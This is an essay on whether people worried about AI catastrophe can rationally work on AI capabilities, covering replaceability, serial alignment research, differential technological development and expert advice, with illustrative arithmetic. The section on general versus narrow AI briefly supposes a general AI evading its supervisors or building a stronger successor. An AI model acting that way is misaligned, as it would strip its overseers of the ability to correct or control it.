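# Whether working on AI capabilities can be a rational response to AI risk

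## What is being asked, and who has asked it

Capabilities research is work whose main effect is to make AI systems able to do more, or to do it more cheaply. Safety research is work meant to make AI systems behave as intended and to prevent catastrophe; the part concerned with the systems' goals is called alignment research. Most writers who think advanced AI could cause a catastrophe advise others who think so to do safety research and avoid capabilities research. Some people who share this belief work on capabilities anyway, and a few of them founded the companies that now lead the field. Whether this can be rational depends on how faster progress changes the danger, how much difference one researcher makes, and what the researcher gains from a capabilities job.

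Suppose a machine-learning engineer believes that AI may wipe out humanity within her lifetime. A company that trains some of the world's most capable models offers her a job making its training runs more efficient, so that the same computing budget produces a stronger model. She has applied for safety jobs without getting one. If she accepts the offer, she will learn how such models work from the inside, earn a great deal, and work near the people who decide what the company releases, but she will also bring the catastrophe she fears closer. If she declines, the company will probably hire someone else, who may not be worried about the risk at all.

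People face this choice in practice. In *Request*, Soares (2023) asked everyone who pushes the frontier of AI capability directly, and for its own sake, to stop. Nate Soares then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley that works to prevent human extinction from AI. One reader replied that he was looking for a safety job but that such jobs were hard to get outside the United States. He was unsure whether the request covered front-end work at OpenAI, infrastructure work at a strong company that was not in the lead, a job at a hedge fund that invests in AI, or a job at a firm that adds to OpenAI's profits by building products on its models. Another commenter advised him to work on applications of existing AI and to avoid even front-end and infrastructure jobs at companies that advance the frontier. Soares did not ask for a permanent halt, because he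 thinks it imperative to build general AI eventually. He also exempted alignment researchers whose work advances capabilities as an unwanted side effect.

### General AI and narrow AI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI), or general AI, is AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. According to TIME's profile of Shane Legg, the physicist Mark Gubrud first used the term in 1997. Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, came up with it independently in 2002. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human ability. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. A frontier company trains the most capable general AI models of its time.

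The worry is about general AI, not narrow systems such as a medical image classifier. Engineers train the classifier on scans that doctors have labelled, and it returns a probability that a new scan contains a tumour. If it misses tumours in one group of patients, some of them will die, but the harm is limited to one kind of decision in one kind of clinic. The hospital can check the results against biopsies and withdraw the software, and the classifier has no abilities that would help it resist. A general AI could write software, plan over long periods, persuade people and carry out AI research. It might use those abilities to evade the people supervising it or build a stronger successor, so a flaw in its goals could have effects that nobody can reverse.

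This contrast also divides work within machine learning. *Anonymous advice* (Hilton, 2023), a consultation of experts written up for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, defines capabilities work broadly, as making AI systems better at some specific skill. One of the experts thought this label too coarse to judge a project by. In this expert's view, the work that needs scrutiny is work that removes bottlenecks on the way to general AI, especially by making it cheaper to train large models with a broad understanding of the world. Such work includes better model designs, better optimisers (the procedures that adjust a model during training), lower-precision arithmetic and improved hardware. The expert thought that applying machine learning to a practical problem needs less scrutiny, because the effects on that problem and on the researcher's career probably outweigh any effect on general AI.

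Work on a narrow task can end up advancing general AI. Residual connections, shortcuts that let engineers train much deeper networks, were developed for image recognition in 2015 and are now standard in large language models. Safety research can also advance general AI, since teaching a language model to follow instructions makes it not only better behaved but more useful, and therefore more profitable to develop further. An increase in general capability that is a side effect of safety research is called a capabilities externality. Our engineer's offer is easier to classify, because making large general models cheaper to train is clearly capabilities research.

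### Three questions

People debating whether an engineer should take a job in AI capabilities often confuse three questions that can have different answers. Would it be bad for the world if general AI arrived sooner? Would this engineer do more harm than good in that job? Could she do more good elsewhere, especially in safety research?

Some notation helps distinguish them. Let *h* be the expected harm from any speed-up she personally causes. Let *b* be the good the job does in other ways, such as through what she learns, whom she influences and what she goes on to do later. Let *s* be the good she would do in the best safety job open to her. Each is a counterfactual effect, meaning the difference between what happens if she acts and what would have happened otherwise. If the company would otherwise have hired an equally good engineer a month later, *h* is only the expected harm from filling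 the job a month sooner, which may be small even if the company's work as a whole is very dangerous.

The capabilities job does net harm if *b* is smaller than *h*, and less good than the safety job if *b − h* is smaller than *s*. For example, if *h* is 2, *b* is 5 and *s* is 10, in invented units, faster progress is bad for the world, but her job does 3 units of net good. She should still turn it down, because the safety job would do 10. If no safety employer will hire her, and her only other offer is from an online shop where she would have no effect on AI risk, the capabilities job becomes the better choice. But if *h* is 8 instead of 2, the capabilities job does 3 units of net harm, and the online shop is better.

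Much of the disagreement is about how large these quantities are, and both camps tend to answer one question with evidence about another. Evidence that safety research is more valuable does not show that capabilities research does damage. Evidence that a single engineer barely changes the pace of progress is a reason to think *h* is small, but it has no bearing on *s*, so it cannot establish that the job is a good use of the engineer's time. Some people also have objections that do not fit into the sum at all. One of the experts who answered 80,000 Hours considered publishing capability advances unacceptable, on grounds of duty as well as consequences. A person who thinks it wrong to take part in building something that may kill everyone will not be persuaded by the argument that somebody else would have built it.

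### Founders who feared AI

MIRI, whose former head asked capabilities researchers to stop, was originally meant to accelerate progress towards smarter-than-human AI, according to its own published history. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on AI, founded it with Brian and Sabine Atkins in July 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. According to *MIRI 2024 mission and strategy update* (Bourgon 2024), the founders had this goal because they assumed that greater-than-human intelligence would bring greater-than-human morality. On that assumption, delay only postpones a benefit. *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky 2000) set 2010 as the target date for greater-than-human intelligence and explained why 2005 would be better.

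Documents from the institute's first years show a concern for safety alongside the ambition to build AI, so its history is not a simple conversion from speed to safety. Its tax filings for 2000 to 2006, reproduced in the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, gave its mission as creating a "Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". "Friendly" was Yudkowsky's word for an AI with benevolent goals. By its author's own account, large parts of *The Plan to Singularity* were obsolete by September 2000. When the institute began to take donations in 2001, Yudkowsky announced in *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status* that it was already urging Friendly AI on other projects, and that its long-term purpose was to build the first smarter-than-human AI itself. Between 2000 and about 2003, Yudkowsky changed his view of how hard the problem was. He concluded that intelligence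 does not bring morality with it, and the institute moved most of its research to alignment.

The institute's original wish for speed is a poor example of capabilities work as a response to risk, because its founders expected at the time that a smarter machine would be a better one. The 2001 plan comes closer, since it had a group that saw the danger try to build the system first and build it well. MIRI has since given up on that plan too, and now holds that the only reasonable response is to stop AI development until somebody has solved the alignment problem.

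Legg founded DeepMind with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman in 2010. TIME describes its mission as solving intelligence by developing general AI and then using it to solve humanity's problems, with no mention of danger. The evidence of worry comes from Legg, who in a 2011 interview ranked AI first among the risks to humanity this century, and who has led the company's technical safety team for general AI. The company, now called Google DeepMind after merging with another Google laboratory, says it builds AI "safely and responsibly", but its current description is weak evidence of the founders' motives.

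AI risk was a more central concern for OpenAI's founders. Sam Altman wrote in February 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. That December he, Elon Musk and others launched OpenAI as a non-profit, and argued that once human-level AI came within reach, the world would need a leading research institution that put a good outcome for everyone above its own interest. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start assisting any safety-conscious project that came close to building general AI before it did. In 2021 Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and several other former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, which argues that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave it to others.

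In 2023, the heads of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all signed a one-sentence statement calling for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority on the scale of pandemics and nuclear war. This doesn't prove they were sincere, since a founder who wants to hire worried researchers has a reason to sound worried. Suspicion of their wider circle goes back at least to 2015, when the journalist Dylan Matthews joked that computer science majors had convinced each other that computer science research would save the world. Still, Altman and Legg voiced their fears before their companies had much to gain from it, which is some evidence that they were sincere, though sincere founders can be mistaken about how their companies will affect the risk.

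### What the experts told 80,000 Hours

The most direct discussion of the engineer's question is in the consultation that Hilton wrote up. 80,000 Hours, which advises people on how to do good with their careers, asked the 22 people it thought best informed to summarise their views on taking roles that advance AI capabilities. It knew that their views differed. Eleven replied, and the charity published their answers in full, anonymously and with only minor edits, without endorsing them.

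The eleven replies differ widely. On a rough reading, three experts strongly oppose capabilities work and a fourth tells readers to be sceptical by default. Two broadly accept it, and one of those thinks that people concerned with AI risk worry too much about speeding up capabilities. The other five say it depends on particulars such as how senior the role is, whether the employer publishes its results, or what the work does for alignment. These groups are not sharply divided. One of the strongest opponents makes an exception for capabilities research done in strict secrecy by a team that understands the danger, and the expert who thinks the worry is overdone still agrees that speeding up capabilities is bad, all else equal. In the notation above, the latter view corresponds to a positive *h* and a larger *b*.

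80,000 Hours chose the group for its variety, and half of it did not answer, so we cannot infer from the counts what share of experts holds each view. The charity claims only that the replies probably give a reasonable picture of the range of views. The respondents were anonymous, which may have made them franker, but readers who suspect self-interest cannot check how many of them worked at frontier companies.

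The charity drew on these replies and a follow-up survey for its own advice, which was that "it's complicated". *Should you work at a leading AI lab*, first published in June 2023, said that a job at such a company could be the most valuable option for some readers and that some roles might be very harmful. The charity revised the article in May 2024, and 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2024) explains that events over the previous year had made the charity more concerned about such jobs, though it still thought they made sense for some people.

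By late 2026 the frontier companies were themselves asking for a slower pace while continuing to compete. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that on 30 November Anthropic put off the main training of its next model until at least January, and OpenAI's leaders proposed limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), Anthropic had by then moved dozens of engineers from capabilities to safety and security work, but its smaller-scale research continued.

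## How earlier general AI leaves less time for safety work

The main argument that faster AI progress does harm is that it leaves less time for safety research. The argument has four premises. Nobody knows how to build a general AI that reliably behaves as intended. Finding out will take years, however many people work on it. At the present pace, somebody will build general AI before safety researchers have finished. And if that system causes a catastrophe, nobody will get to try again. Someone who accepts all four should expect building general AI earlier to be more dangerous, and should therefore put *h*, the expected harm from one researcher's speed-up, above zero. The size of *h* depends largely on the second premise, which is also the most disputed.

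The evidence for the first and third premises is mostly expert opinion. One expert who answered 80,000 Hours wrote that there was no plan for keeping general AI from destroying the world. Another wrote that capabilities were outpacing alignment, and that humanity could not coordinate well enough to stop the most overoptimistic developer from going ahead. However, there is no agreed unit for progress in alignment, so nobody can measure how far it lags behind capabilities.

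The fourth premise distinguishes general AI from most dangerous technologies, which people have made safer by trial and error. In *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (2024), the Astera Institute researcher Michael Nielsen gives the example of the de Havilland Comet, the first commercial jet airliner. Three Comets crashed in the first year, and other manufacturers quickly learned to build much safer jets. Nielsen calls this process a safety loop. It works well when the danger to customers is immediate and obvious, and badly when the harm falls on third parties, comes late or is hard to measure. It cannot work at all after an existential catastrophe. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) lists the futility of trial and error among the features that make such risks a special category. The premise is weaker if less capable systems fail first, in ways that people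 survive and can learn from.

### The order in which technologies arrive

The same paper introduced differential technological development, the policy that people now most often draw from the argument. It means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against other technologies. Bostrom thought it probably impossible to stop the world from developing a technology with large commercial potential, because there are many independent powers and surveillance is limited. But people can influence how fast each technology develops, and perhaps the order in which technologies arrive. In biology, the policy means promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors while delaying biological weapons for as long as possible. In AI, it seems to favour safety research over capabilities research.

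In his 2002 discussion of differential technological development, Bostrom named superintelligence as a technology especially worth promoting. He reasoned that humanity would have to face its dangers eventually and that it could help against other risks, such as self-replicating nanotechnology. Nielsen suspects that few people today would count work on superintelligence as differential technological development, and he doubts that the category is defined well enough to guide funding. A missile shield, for example, looks protective but may tempt its owner to strike first. Some well-informed people told Nielsen that brain-computer interfaces were obviously defensive, and others that they were obviously offensive.

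Nielsen concludes that sorting technologies into two lists is not enough to satisfy the principle. People with different outlooks need to re-evaluate the sorting regularly and independently, and society has to support the protective work that markets undersupply. He also thinks Bostrom dismissed bans too quickly, since an imperfect ban can still help, just as a lock helps even though it will not stop a determined burglar. He thinks a society that prioritized the principle would put alignment first and slow or pause capabilities work that hurts it. But he finds it at least plausible that developing protective technologies will require superintelligence, which is close to Bostrom's original position.

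The principle is also hard to apply to research that advances safety and capabilities together. Some researchers consider such work good on balance if it yields two units of alignment progress for each unit of capabilities progress. Soares, the former head of MIRI, rejected this reasoning in 2022 with a toy model.

### Serial and parallel research

Soares gives an example in which aligning general AI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 are parallel, so many people can work on them at once. They divide into five-year pieces, which 180 people could finish in five years. In a more realistic version, 1,800 people take ten years, because only a tenth of them do the job correctly, and only half the time. The other 100 person-years form four pieces of 25 years each. Four researchers can work on these pieces side by side, but nobody can finish one in less than 25 years, because each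 step depends on the one before. Serial time is calendar time that extra people cannot shorten, like these 25 years.

Suppose general AI is 26 years away. If work on all four serial pieces starts now, it will end with a year to spare. Then a group of researchers does something that completes all 900 parallel person-years but also brings general AI forward by two years. General AI now arrives in year 24, when each serial piece is a year short. Researchers still don't know how to align it, even though they have done 996 of the 1,000 person-years and the group's work looks excellent when judged by the ratio. The group's help may not have been needed, since 36 people working steadily could have finished the parallel work in 25 years.

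The result depends on the length of the longest serial piece, and hardly at all on the serial share of the work. If three of the four serial pieces turned out to be parallel, the serial share would fall from 10 per cent to 2.5 per cent, but losing two years would be just as fatal. If every serial piece took only ten years, losing two would do no damage, and could even be worthwhile if too few people would otherwise have worked on the parallel part. The table compares the original date with the earlier one, assuming in each case that the speed-up completes the parallel work.

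| Longest serial piece | Parallel work without the speed-up | General AI in year 26 | General AI in year 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 years | finished | aligned | not aligned |
| 25 years | unfinished | not aligned | not aligned |
| 10 years | finished | aligned | aligned |
| 10 years | unfinished | not aligned | aligned |
| 40 years | finished or unfinished | not aligned | not aligned |

The speed-up does damage only in the first row, because the longest piece there takes more than 24 years and no more than 26. Nobody knows the true length, so in practice we can only estimate the probability of damage. Someone who thought every length from zero to 50 years equally likely would put a 4 per cent chance on it falling in that two-year range. They would have to weigh this against the chance of being in the fourth row, where the speed-up prevents a catastrophe. Soares calls the two lost years a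 death sentence, which is true in his example because he set the arrival date just beyond the time the serial work needs. He acknowledges that his real view is more complicated, but he expects serial time to be a key resource.

Soares argues from the history of science. He finds it hard to imagine general relativity, or Alexander Grothendieck's rebuilding of algebraic geometry, without somebody withdrawing for years to rework the concepts. He also thinks fields often form around slightly wrong ideas, and that it takes a new generation to replace them. If alignment needs three such rounds, five years will not be enough, however many people work on it. He considers theoretical work mostly serial, the study of how existing systems behave mostly parallel, and much current alignment research somewhere in between. He is fairly confident that a large share of the people who do capabilities work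 at companies such as OpenAI and DeepMind, and justify it as helping alignment, do more harm than good.

How soon researchers expect general AI can also change what they work on. The Future of Life Institute's *Optimizing AI Safety Research*, an interview with the Oxford researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt, suggests that if general AI were five years away, researchers should perhaps do only the most essential work, such as making AI systems more transparent. With thirty years, they could probably do more theoretical work. If Soares is right about which work is serial, researchers facing a short deadline would drop the work that most needs an early start.

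Safety research may go faster once there is a general AI to study. One of the experts who answered 80,000 Hours accepts this but thinks it will not help enough. For example, a problem might take 20 years to solve without a general AI to study and 10 years with one, and somebody might cause a catastrophe 5 years after general AI is invented. Researchers who wait for the invention will have solved only half the problem when the catastrophe comes. If they start now, and their progress carries over, they complete a twentieth of the problem each year before the invention and a tenth each year after it, so they need at least ten years before general AI arrives. For each year that capabilities research brings the invention forward, they complete a twentieth less of the problem before the catastrophe, because they still get only five years of faster work.

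The example depends on those five years staying fixed. If humanity had ten years after the invention, researchers could begin on the day it happened and still finish. AI systems that do safety research might also shorten the ten years of work.

### Whether alignment is as serial as the model assumes

Soares's readers questioned several of his assumptions. One pointed out that his examples come from mathematics and theory, where work is unusually serial, while engineering can absorb many more people, as the rapid technical progress of wartime shows. Another replied that alignment is not yet an engineering problem, because nobody knows how to do it even in principle, but that large numbers of engineers can help with the rest once somebody does. They disagree about how much of the remaining work is conceptual, and the model assumes an answer.

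Another objection was that the model assumes alignment requires a complete theory. Researchers might instead develop a craft of alignment that works for systems about as capable as people, and improve it as more capable systems appear. If capabilities grew slowly enough, the craft could keep up with them. Shorter pieces of work with separate deadlines would then replace the 25-year ones, and a small speed-up would be less likely to be fatal. But this depends on developers not building systems more powerful than they know how to align. One defender of theoretical work added that it aims to find concepts that explain how alignment works, which a craft might also need, and rarely aims to prove that a system is safe.

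Building general AI may also involve serial steps. *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* cites work arguing that standard models of AI research neglect limits on how much of it can be done in parallel. If the arrival date of general AI depends on a long chain of serial steps, a capabilities researcher who contributes only to the parallel part does not bring that date forward. The reader who raised this possibility against Soares suspected that Soares expects few such steps to remain, because something like current methods may be enough to reach general AI.

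In *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI*, Yudkowsky argued in 2013 that safety work is more serial than capabilities work. He thought that developers could more easily assemble an unsafe AI from many pieces and would gain more from computing power, while Friendly AI (FAI) would need deeper mathematics and more insight. He concluded that slower economic growth would be good news because it would postpone the deadline for safety work. One commenter gave all his assumptions together less than a 1 per cent chance of being true. In reply, *Economic growth and parallelization of work* argued that growth helps serial research, because a more productive economy lets one person do in sequence what several people would otherwise have done side by side. This reply is weaker as a defence of our engineer's job, because making large models cheaper to train brings general AI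 closer directly but does not obviously give a theorist more hours to think.

Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, gave serial work less weight in a 2014 article for the Global Priorities Project. He accepted it as a reason to start early but was less certain of it than of any other factor he discussed, and the examples he knew from business involved a couple of years at most. He weighed it against what he called nearsightedness, the difficulty of knowing which work will be useful against a distant danger. He thought research on a specific risk decades ahead could easily have less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later, because it may address the wrong risk, or the right one in the wrong way. If so, losing a year while general AI is still distant does less harm than Soares's model implies.

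### Time for laws and institutions

Governments need calendar time as well. Suppose, for illustration, that a legislature takes two years to pass a law requiring safety tests, a new regulator takes another year to hire people who can run them, and companies take another year to comply. Each step must wait for the one before it, so the process takes four years even if the government spends ten times as much. If general AI arrives after three years, the law will have passed, but companies won't yet be complying with it. The delay matters because companies and their customers have too little reason to prevent harm to everyone else. Nielsen notes that societies dealt with dangers such as acid rain and the hole in the ozone layer largely by building special mechanisms outside the market.

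The downsides of earlier general AI, according to one expert who answered 80,000 Hours, include less time for governance and for people who worry about the risk to rise to positions of influence. There would also be less time for geopolitics to change, but the expert could not tell whether this would be good or bad. According to *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage*, if general AI arrives later, it will probably also improve more slowly once it comes, which would make it easier for institutions to respond. *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage*, by the research organisation Forethought, agrees that a later arrival would give society more time to deal with the other problems AI brings, but expects authoritarian countries to control more of the future in that case.

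### When a spare year is worth most

In Soares's model, the lost years do the same damage whether they come early or late. In Cotton-Barratt's model, from *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (2015), they do more damage when less time remains. He argued that when nobody knows even roughly how hard a problem is, the chance of solving it rises approximately with the logarithm of the total work done, so each doubling of the work adds the same amount. A speed-up therefore always does some harm, but no single lost year is decisive. If a doubling adds 10 percentage points and the number of researchers stays constant, losing two years out of 26 lowers the chance of success by a little over 1 point, while losing two out of six lowers it by almost 6.

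Cotton-Barratt returned to the question of timing in *Safety tax functions* (2024). The safety tax is the amount developers spend on safety as a percentage of what they spend on capability. Some safety problems need solving only once. For example, once builders have fire-resistant materials, they can use them in much larger buildings at little extra cost. Other problems, such as computer security, keep growing because each advance creates new ways to attack. Most technologies involve both kinds, so the tax needed to stay safe typically rises to a peak and then settles at a lower level. For AI, Cotton-Barratt expects the peak when systems are mildly to moderately superintelligent.

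Suppose developers have steadily put a tenth as much work into safety as into capability, for totals of 10 and 100 units. Ten units of safety work were enough for earlier systems, but systems at the peak need 40. If safety researchers do 10 units a year, developers have to pause capability work for three years while researchers do the other 30. An extra year long before the peak could also supply 10 units, but only if researchers already knew what to work on, which is less likely the earlier the year comes because of what Ord calls nearsightedness. Early time still matters for research with many steps that must be done in order, because a 25-year project started at the peak would not finish in time.

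Two speed-ups of equal length can therefore do different amounts of harm. An efficiency gain that brings every later stage forward by a month takes away a month of early preparation, while one that lets developers pass through the peak a month faster takes away a month when researchers can study the dangerous systems directly. One of Soares's readers considered a similar period, the time between understanding roughly what general AI will look like and reaching strong superintelligence, and guessed that each doubling of it could be worth 0.5 to 1 per cent of the value of the future.

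Developers may be unwilling to accept a high safety tax at the peak, since competitors who skip it can undercut them. *Can the safety tax be highly concentrated* (2026) proposes reserving expensive, very safe AI agents for the less than 1 per cent of tasks that carry a catastrophic risk, which would keep the average cost low. Researchers would still have to design those agents and learn to recognise the dangerous tasks before the peak.

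## What one more researcher adds to capabilities or to safety

Even if general AI is more dangerous if it arrives sooner, a researcher is responsible only for the speed-up that would not have happened without her. Many defences of capability jobs rest on this point. Replaceability is the claim that if our engineer turns the offer down, the company will hire somebody else, so accepting it changes little.

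The claim is partly right. Suppose she would do 100 units of work a year and the runner-up 90. The company gains only 10 units by hiring her instead of him. But the runner-up probably stays in the field. He takes a job at a rival and displaces another candidate, who displaces someone elsewhere, until the last person in the chain leaves the field. Her effect on capabilities research as a whole is the difference between her output and that last person's. If the last person would have done 40 units, she adds 60. If companies have more vacancies than suitable applicants, she displaces nobody and adds all 100.

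Replaceability is therefore a good argument only when jobs are scarcer than talent. Frontier companies have plenty of money for jobs. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the prospectus for the company's stock market listing, reports that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still held $131 billion. A company that rich can hire every suitable applicant it finds, so a researcher who declines to work there may well leave it one person short. However, Anthropic seems to find people easily. It grew from 940 employees at the end of 2024 to 5,300 in September 2026, according to Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026).

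People who use this reasoning to defend capabilities work often forget that it applies to safety jobs too. If our engineer declines a job at a non-profit with money for one researcher, the non-profit will hire its runner-up. If the runner-up is nearly as good, our engineer adds little by accepting. Since safety organisations have much less money, replaceability may reduce *s*, the good she would do in safety, by more than it reduces *h*, the harm she would do by speeding up capabilities.

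Projects are replaceable too. One expert who responded to 80,000 Hours said that some capability advances matter less because other people are doing very similar work, or because the advances suit only today's hardware and models and are hard to build on.

### Two opposed estimates

The consultation contains two opposing estimates of how much one person matters. One expert observed that around 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2021, so one more would have increased the number by about a six-thousandth. The expert argued that companies already have billions of dollars in incentives to do capabilities research, so a few individuals worried about AI risk would hardly speed it up, and the benefits of having them in the field are likely to be much larger. The expert did not extend this argument to large companies or funders.

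Another expert wrote that AI talent is extremely concentrated, and that top researchers and engineers individually account for a large amount of total progress. On this view, a talented person who chooses safety over capabilities helps in two ways, by slowing capabilities progress and by speeding up alignment.

The first estimate is based on the number of researchers and the second on their output, so both can be true. Suppose 10,000 people do capabilities research and the best 100 of them produce half the progress. Each of those 100 then accounts for 0.5 per cent of the progress, and each of the other 9,900 for about 0.005 per cent. The first expert would be roughly right about nearly everyone, and the second about the people companies most want to hire.

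The one-in-6,000 figure is also flawed because most NeurIPS authors do not work on general AI. If only 1,000 of the 6,000 did, each would account for a thousandth of that work, six times the expert's figure. The conference count is also five years old.

An exceptional researcher's move between AI companies may affect the companies more than it affects when general AI arrives, because one company loses what the other gains. For example, The Information reported in June 2026 that Noam Shazeer, whose work underpinned the boom in generative AI, was leaving Google DeepMind for OpenAI. The more important question is how much such a researcher would add to safety research, or how much capabilities research would lose if they left it.

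### A worked comparison

Some arithmetic shows how far apart the harm of a capability job and the good of a safety job might be. It needs four assumptions, all of them invented for illustration:

- 10,000 people do capabilities research. They all produce the same amount, and progress is proportional to their number.
- Each year by which general AI comes later lowers the probability of an existential catastrophe by one percentage point.
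- 1,000 people do safety research.
- Doubling the number of safety researchers for one year would lower that probability by two percentage points, and smaller increases help in proportion to the logarithm, as in Cotton-Barratt's model.

If our engineer joins the 10,000 for a year, the field does an extra ten-thousandth of a year's work, so she brings general AI forward by about 53 minutes. She raises the risk by a ten-thousandth of one percentage point, or one in a million.

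If she joins the 1,000 safety researchers instead, their number rises by 0.1%, or about 0.00144 of a doubling. At two percentage points per doubling, this lowers the risk by about 29 in a million. On these assumptions, the harm she would do in the capability job is about a thirtieth of the good she would do in the safety job.

This is the opportunity-cost argument against capabilities work, and it holds even if the job barely changes when general AI arrives. The arithmetic also shows that, for an ordinary researcher, the two parts of the second expert's doubled effect are far from equal. If our engineer gives up a capability job for a safety job, she improves the world's chances by 30 in a million, but only one of those 30 comes from delaying general AI.

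Even a small added risk can mean many expected deaths. If each year of her work added a one-in-a-million chance of a catastrophe that killed everyone now alive, about eight billion people, that would amount to 8,000 expected deaths a year. Most people would refuse a job that they knew would kill 8,000 strangers. Those who think the harm acceptable have to point to larger benefits elsewhere, because contributing only a few minutes doesn't justify it. One of Soares's readers made a related point about safety research, that almost nobody's work can be expected to visibly change anything large, so a tiny effect is no reason to ignore whether it helps or harms.

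### Better head counts, and the money

Using estimates of the real numbers does not change the result much. *Field Building Analysis*, an online reference page that compiles other people's estimates, gives about 1,100 full-time workers in AI safety in 2025, with 600 in technical research and 500 in work such as policy and advocacy. It puts growth at 21 to 30 per cent a year, which suggests about 1,375 workers in 2026. Adding one more worker to that number lowers the risk by 21 in a million. The count covers organisations known for safety work and misses many people in universities and in companies that do not use the label. If the true number were twice as high, one more worker would lower the risk by about 10 in a million.

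Nobody has published a comparable count of capability researchers. Total staff is a poor substitute, since Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry, found that sales was the largest category of job advertisements at both OpenAI and Anthropic. As a rough guess, if a third of Anthropic's 5,300 employees work on making its models more capable, and five other companies have equally large teams, there are 10,600 capability researchers. One more would then bring general AI forward by about 50 minutes for each year they worked.

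That estimate may still be too high. One of Soares's readers guessed that if a fifth of capability researchers left the field, progress would slow by only 5 to 10 per cent, because each additional researcher adds less than the last and computing power drives about half of progress. If the field had 10,000 researchers, each one who left would delay progress by 13 to 26 minutes a year.

The two fields differ much more in money than in people. According to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, a rate of close to $40 billion a year, compared with $433 million in 2023. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) gives $8.95 billion for the first half of 2026, almost four times the figure for a year earlier. Philanthropists spent $110 million to $130 million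 on AI safety in 2024, according to *Field Building Analysis*. Anthropic's spending, at the annual rate above, is therefore more than 300 times the philanthropic funding of the whole safety field in 2024.

The ratio exaggerates the gap, because much of Anthropic's computing power serves paying customers, and companies and governments also pay for safety research. Still, it supports both halves of the opportunity-cost argument. Capabilities research has so much money that it will progress with or without one more engineer, and safety research has so little that useful work has probably been left undone. The gap is also why some people consider taking the high salary and donating part of it.

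### What would reverse the comparison

The table shows how changing one assumption at a time affects the two results. Each number is the effect of a year's work on the probability of catastrophe, in chances per million.

| Assumption | Harm in the capability job | Good in the safety job |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 1 | 29 |
| Both jobs would otherwise go to someone nine-tenths as good, who would then leave the field | 0.1 | 2.9 |
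| The two-point gain takes ten years of doubled staff | 1 | 2.9 |
| She is one of 100 people who produce half of all capability progress | 50 | 29 |
| Safety research achieves nothing | 1 | 0 |
| She has an insight that brings general AI forward by six months | 5,000 | 29 |

The result would reverse only if safety research were nearly worthless. The two jobs balance if doubling the safety staff lowers the risk by 0.07 percentage points instead of two. A pessimist who thinks that present methods will not carry over to general AI, or that companies will ignore the research, could put the value of another safety researcher close to zero. Such a person should avoid both jobs, unless the capability job brings other benefits.

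A poor personal fit has the same effect. Our engineer would have to be about a thirtieth as productive as the average safety researcher for the good to shrink to the size of the harm. This can happen, because a researcher's productivity can be zero, or even negative if she takes up more of her supervisors' time than her work is worth. Her employer may also mistakenly hire her over a better candidate.

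Changing the value placed on time is less likely to reverse the result. A year's delay would have to lower the risk by 29 percentage points for the harm to match the good. Suppose someone thinks that losing two years has a 4 per cent chance of being fatal, because it would cut short research that has to be done in sequence. They value each year at about two percentage points, which raises the harm from one in a million to two in a million.

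The row for the 100 best researchers is based on the assumption that one of them would be only average at safety research. If she were twice as good as average, her figure for safety would be 58 in a million and the comparison would favour safety again. But the harm she would do in capabilities would no longer be small next to the good she would do in safety. For the most productive people, the claim that capabilities work does damage matters about as much as the claim that it wastes their talent.

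An exceptional insight matters much more than ordinary work. Another expert in the consultation, who broadly accepts capabilities work at large companies, gave the example of an insight that speeds up progress by six months, and thinks that revealing it to the employer would probably do net harm. At one percentage point per year, six months adds half a point of risk, or 5,000 in a million, as much as 5,000 years of ordinary capabilities work. A researcher with a 1-in-170 chance of such an insight in a given year would do as much expected harm as an average safety researcher does good. The expert added that the researcher could keep the idea to herself. An ambitious researcher surrounded by colleagues working on the same problem might not do so, but if one of them would have had the idea two months later, she is responsible for only two months of the speedup.

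The calculation also leaves out *b*, the other good the capability job might do. On the original assumptions, *b* would have to exceed one in a million for the job to do net good, and 30 in a million for it to do more good than the safety job. A junior engineer could plausibly exceed the lower threshold through the skills she takes into later safety research, but the higher threshold would require a stronger argument.

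### Publication, investment and imitation

A researcher who publishes a method makes it available to every competitor at once. Suppose our engineer finds a way of training models that saves a company a week. If her employer keeps the method secret and another company reaches general AI first, she may not have changed the date of its arrival at all. If she publishes it, whichever company is leading saves the week too. At one percentage point of risk per year, arriving a week earlier adds about 190 in a million to the risk, which is more than an average safety researcher would remove in six years.

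This is why several of the experts consulted by 80,000 Hours cared more about what happens to the results than about the job itself. The one who called publishing capability advances unacceptable also objected to releasing models and source code, drawing attention to the techniques behind a secret advance, and giving impressive demonstrations that attract newcomers. This expert regarded openness as a betrayal of everyone else and secrecy as a form of cooperation. The expert advised people who need a job in AI to find an employer that does not push the frontier and, ideally, will state clearly that its research will stay closed.

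A promise of secrecy is hard to judge in advance. Another expert warned that teams which say they will go private when it matters tend to publish enough clues for an attentive outsider to work out their methods, often arguing that they could not otherwise hire the best people. Students have less to worry about because the vast majority of their projects do not matter much, according to the expert who wanted to judge projects by whether they remove bottlenecks. That expert thought students should pick the project that teaches them most.

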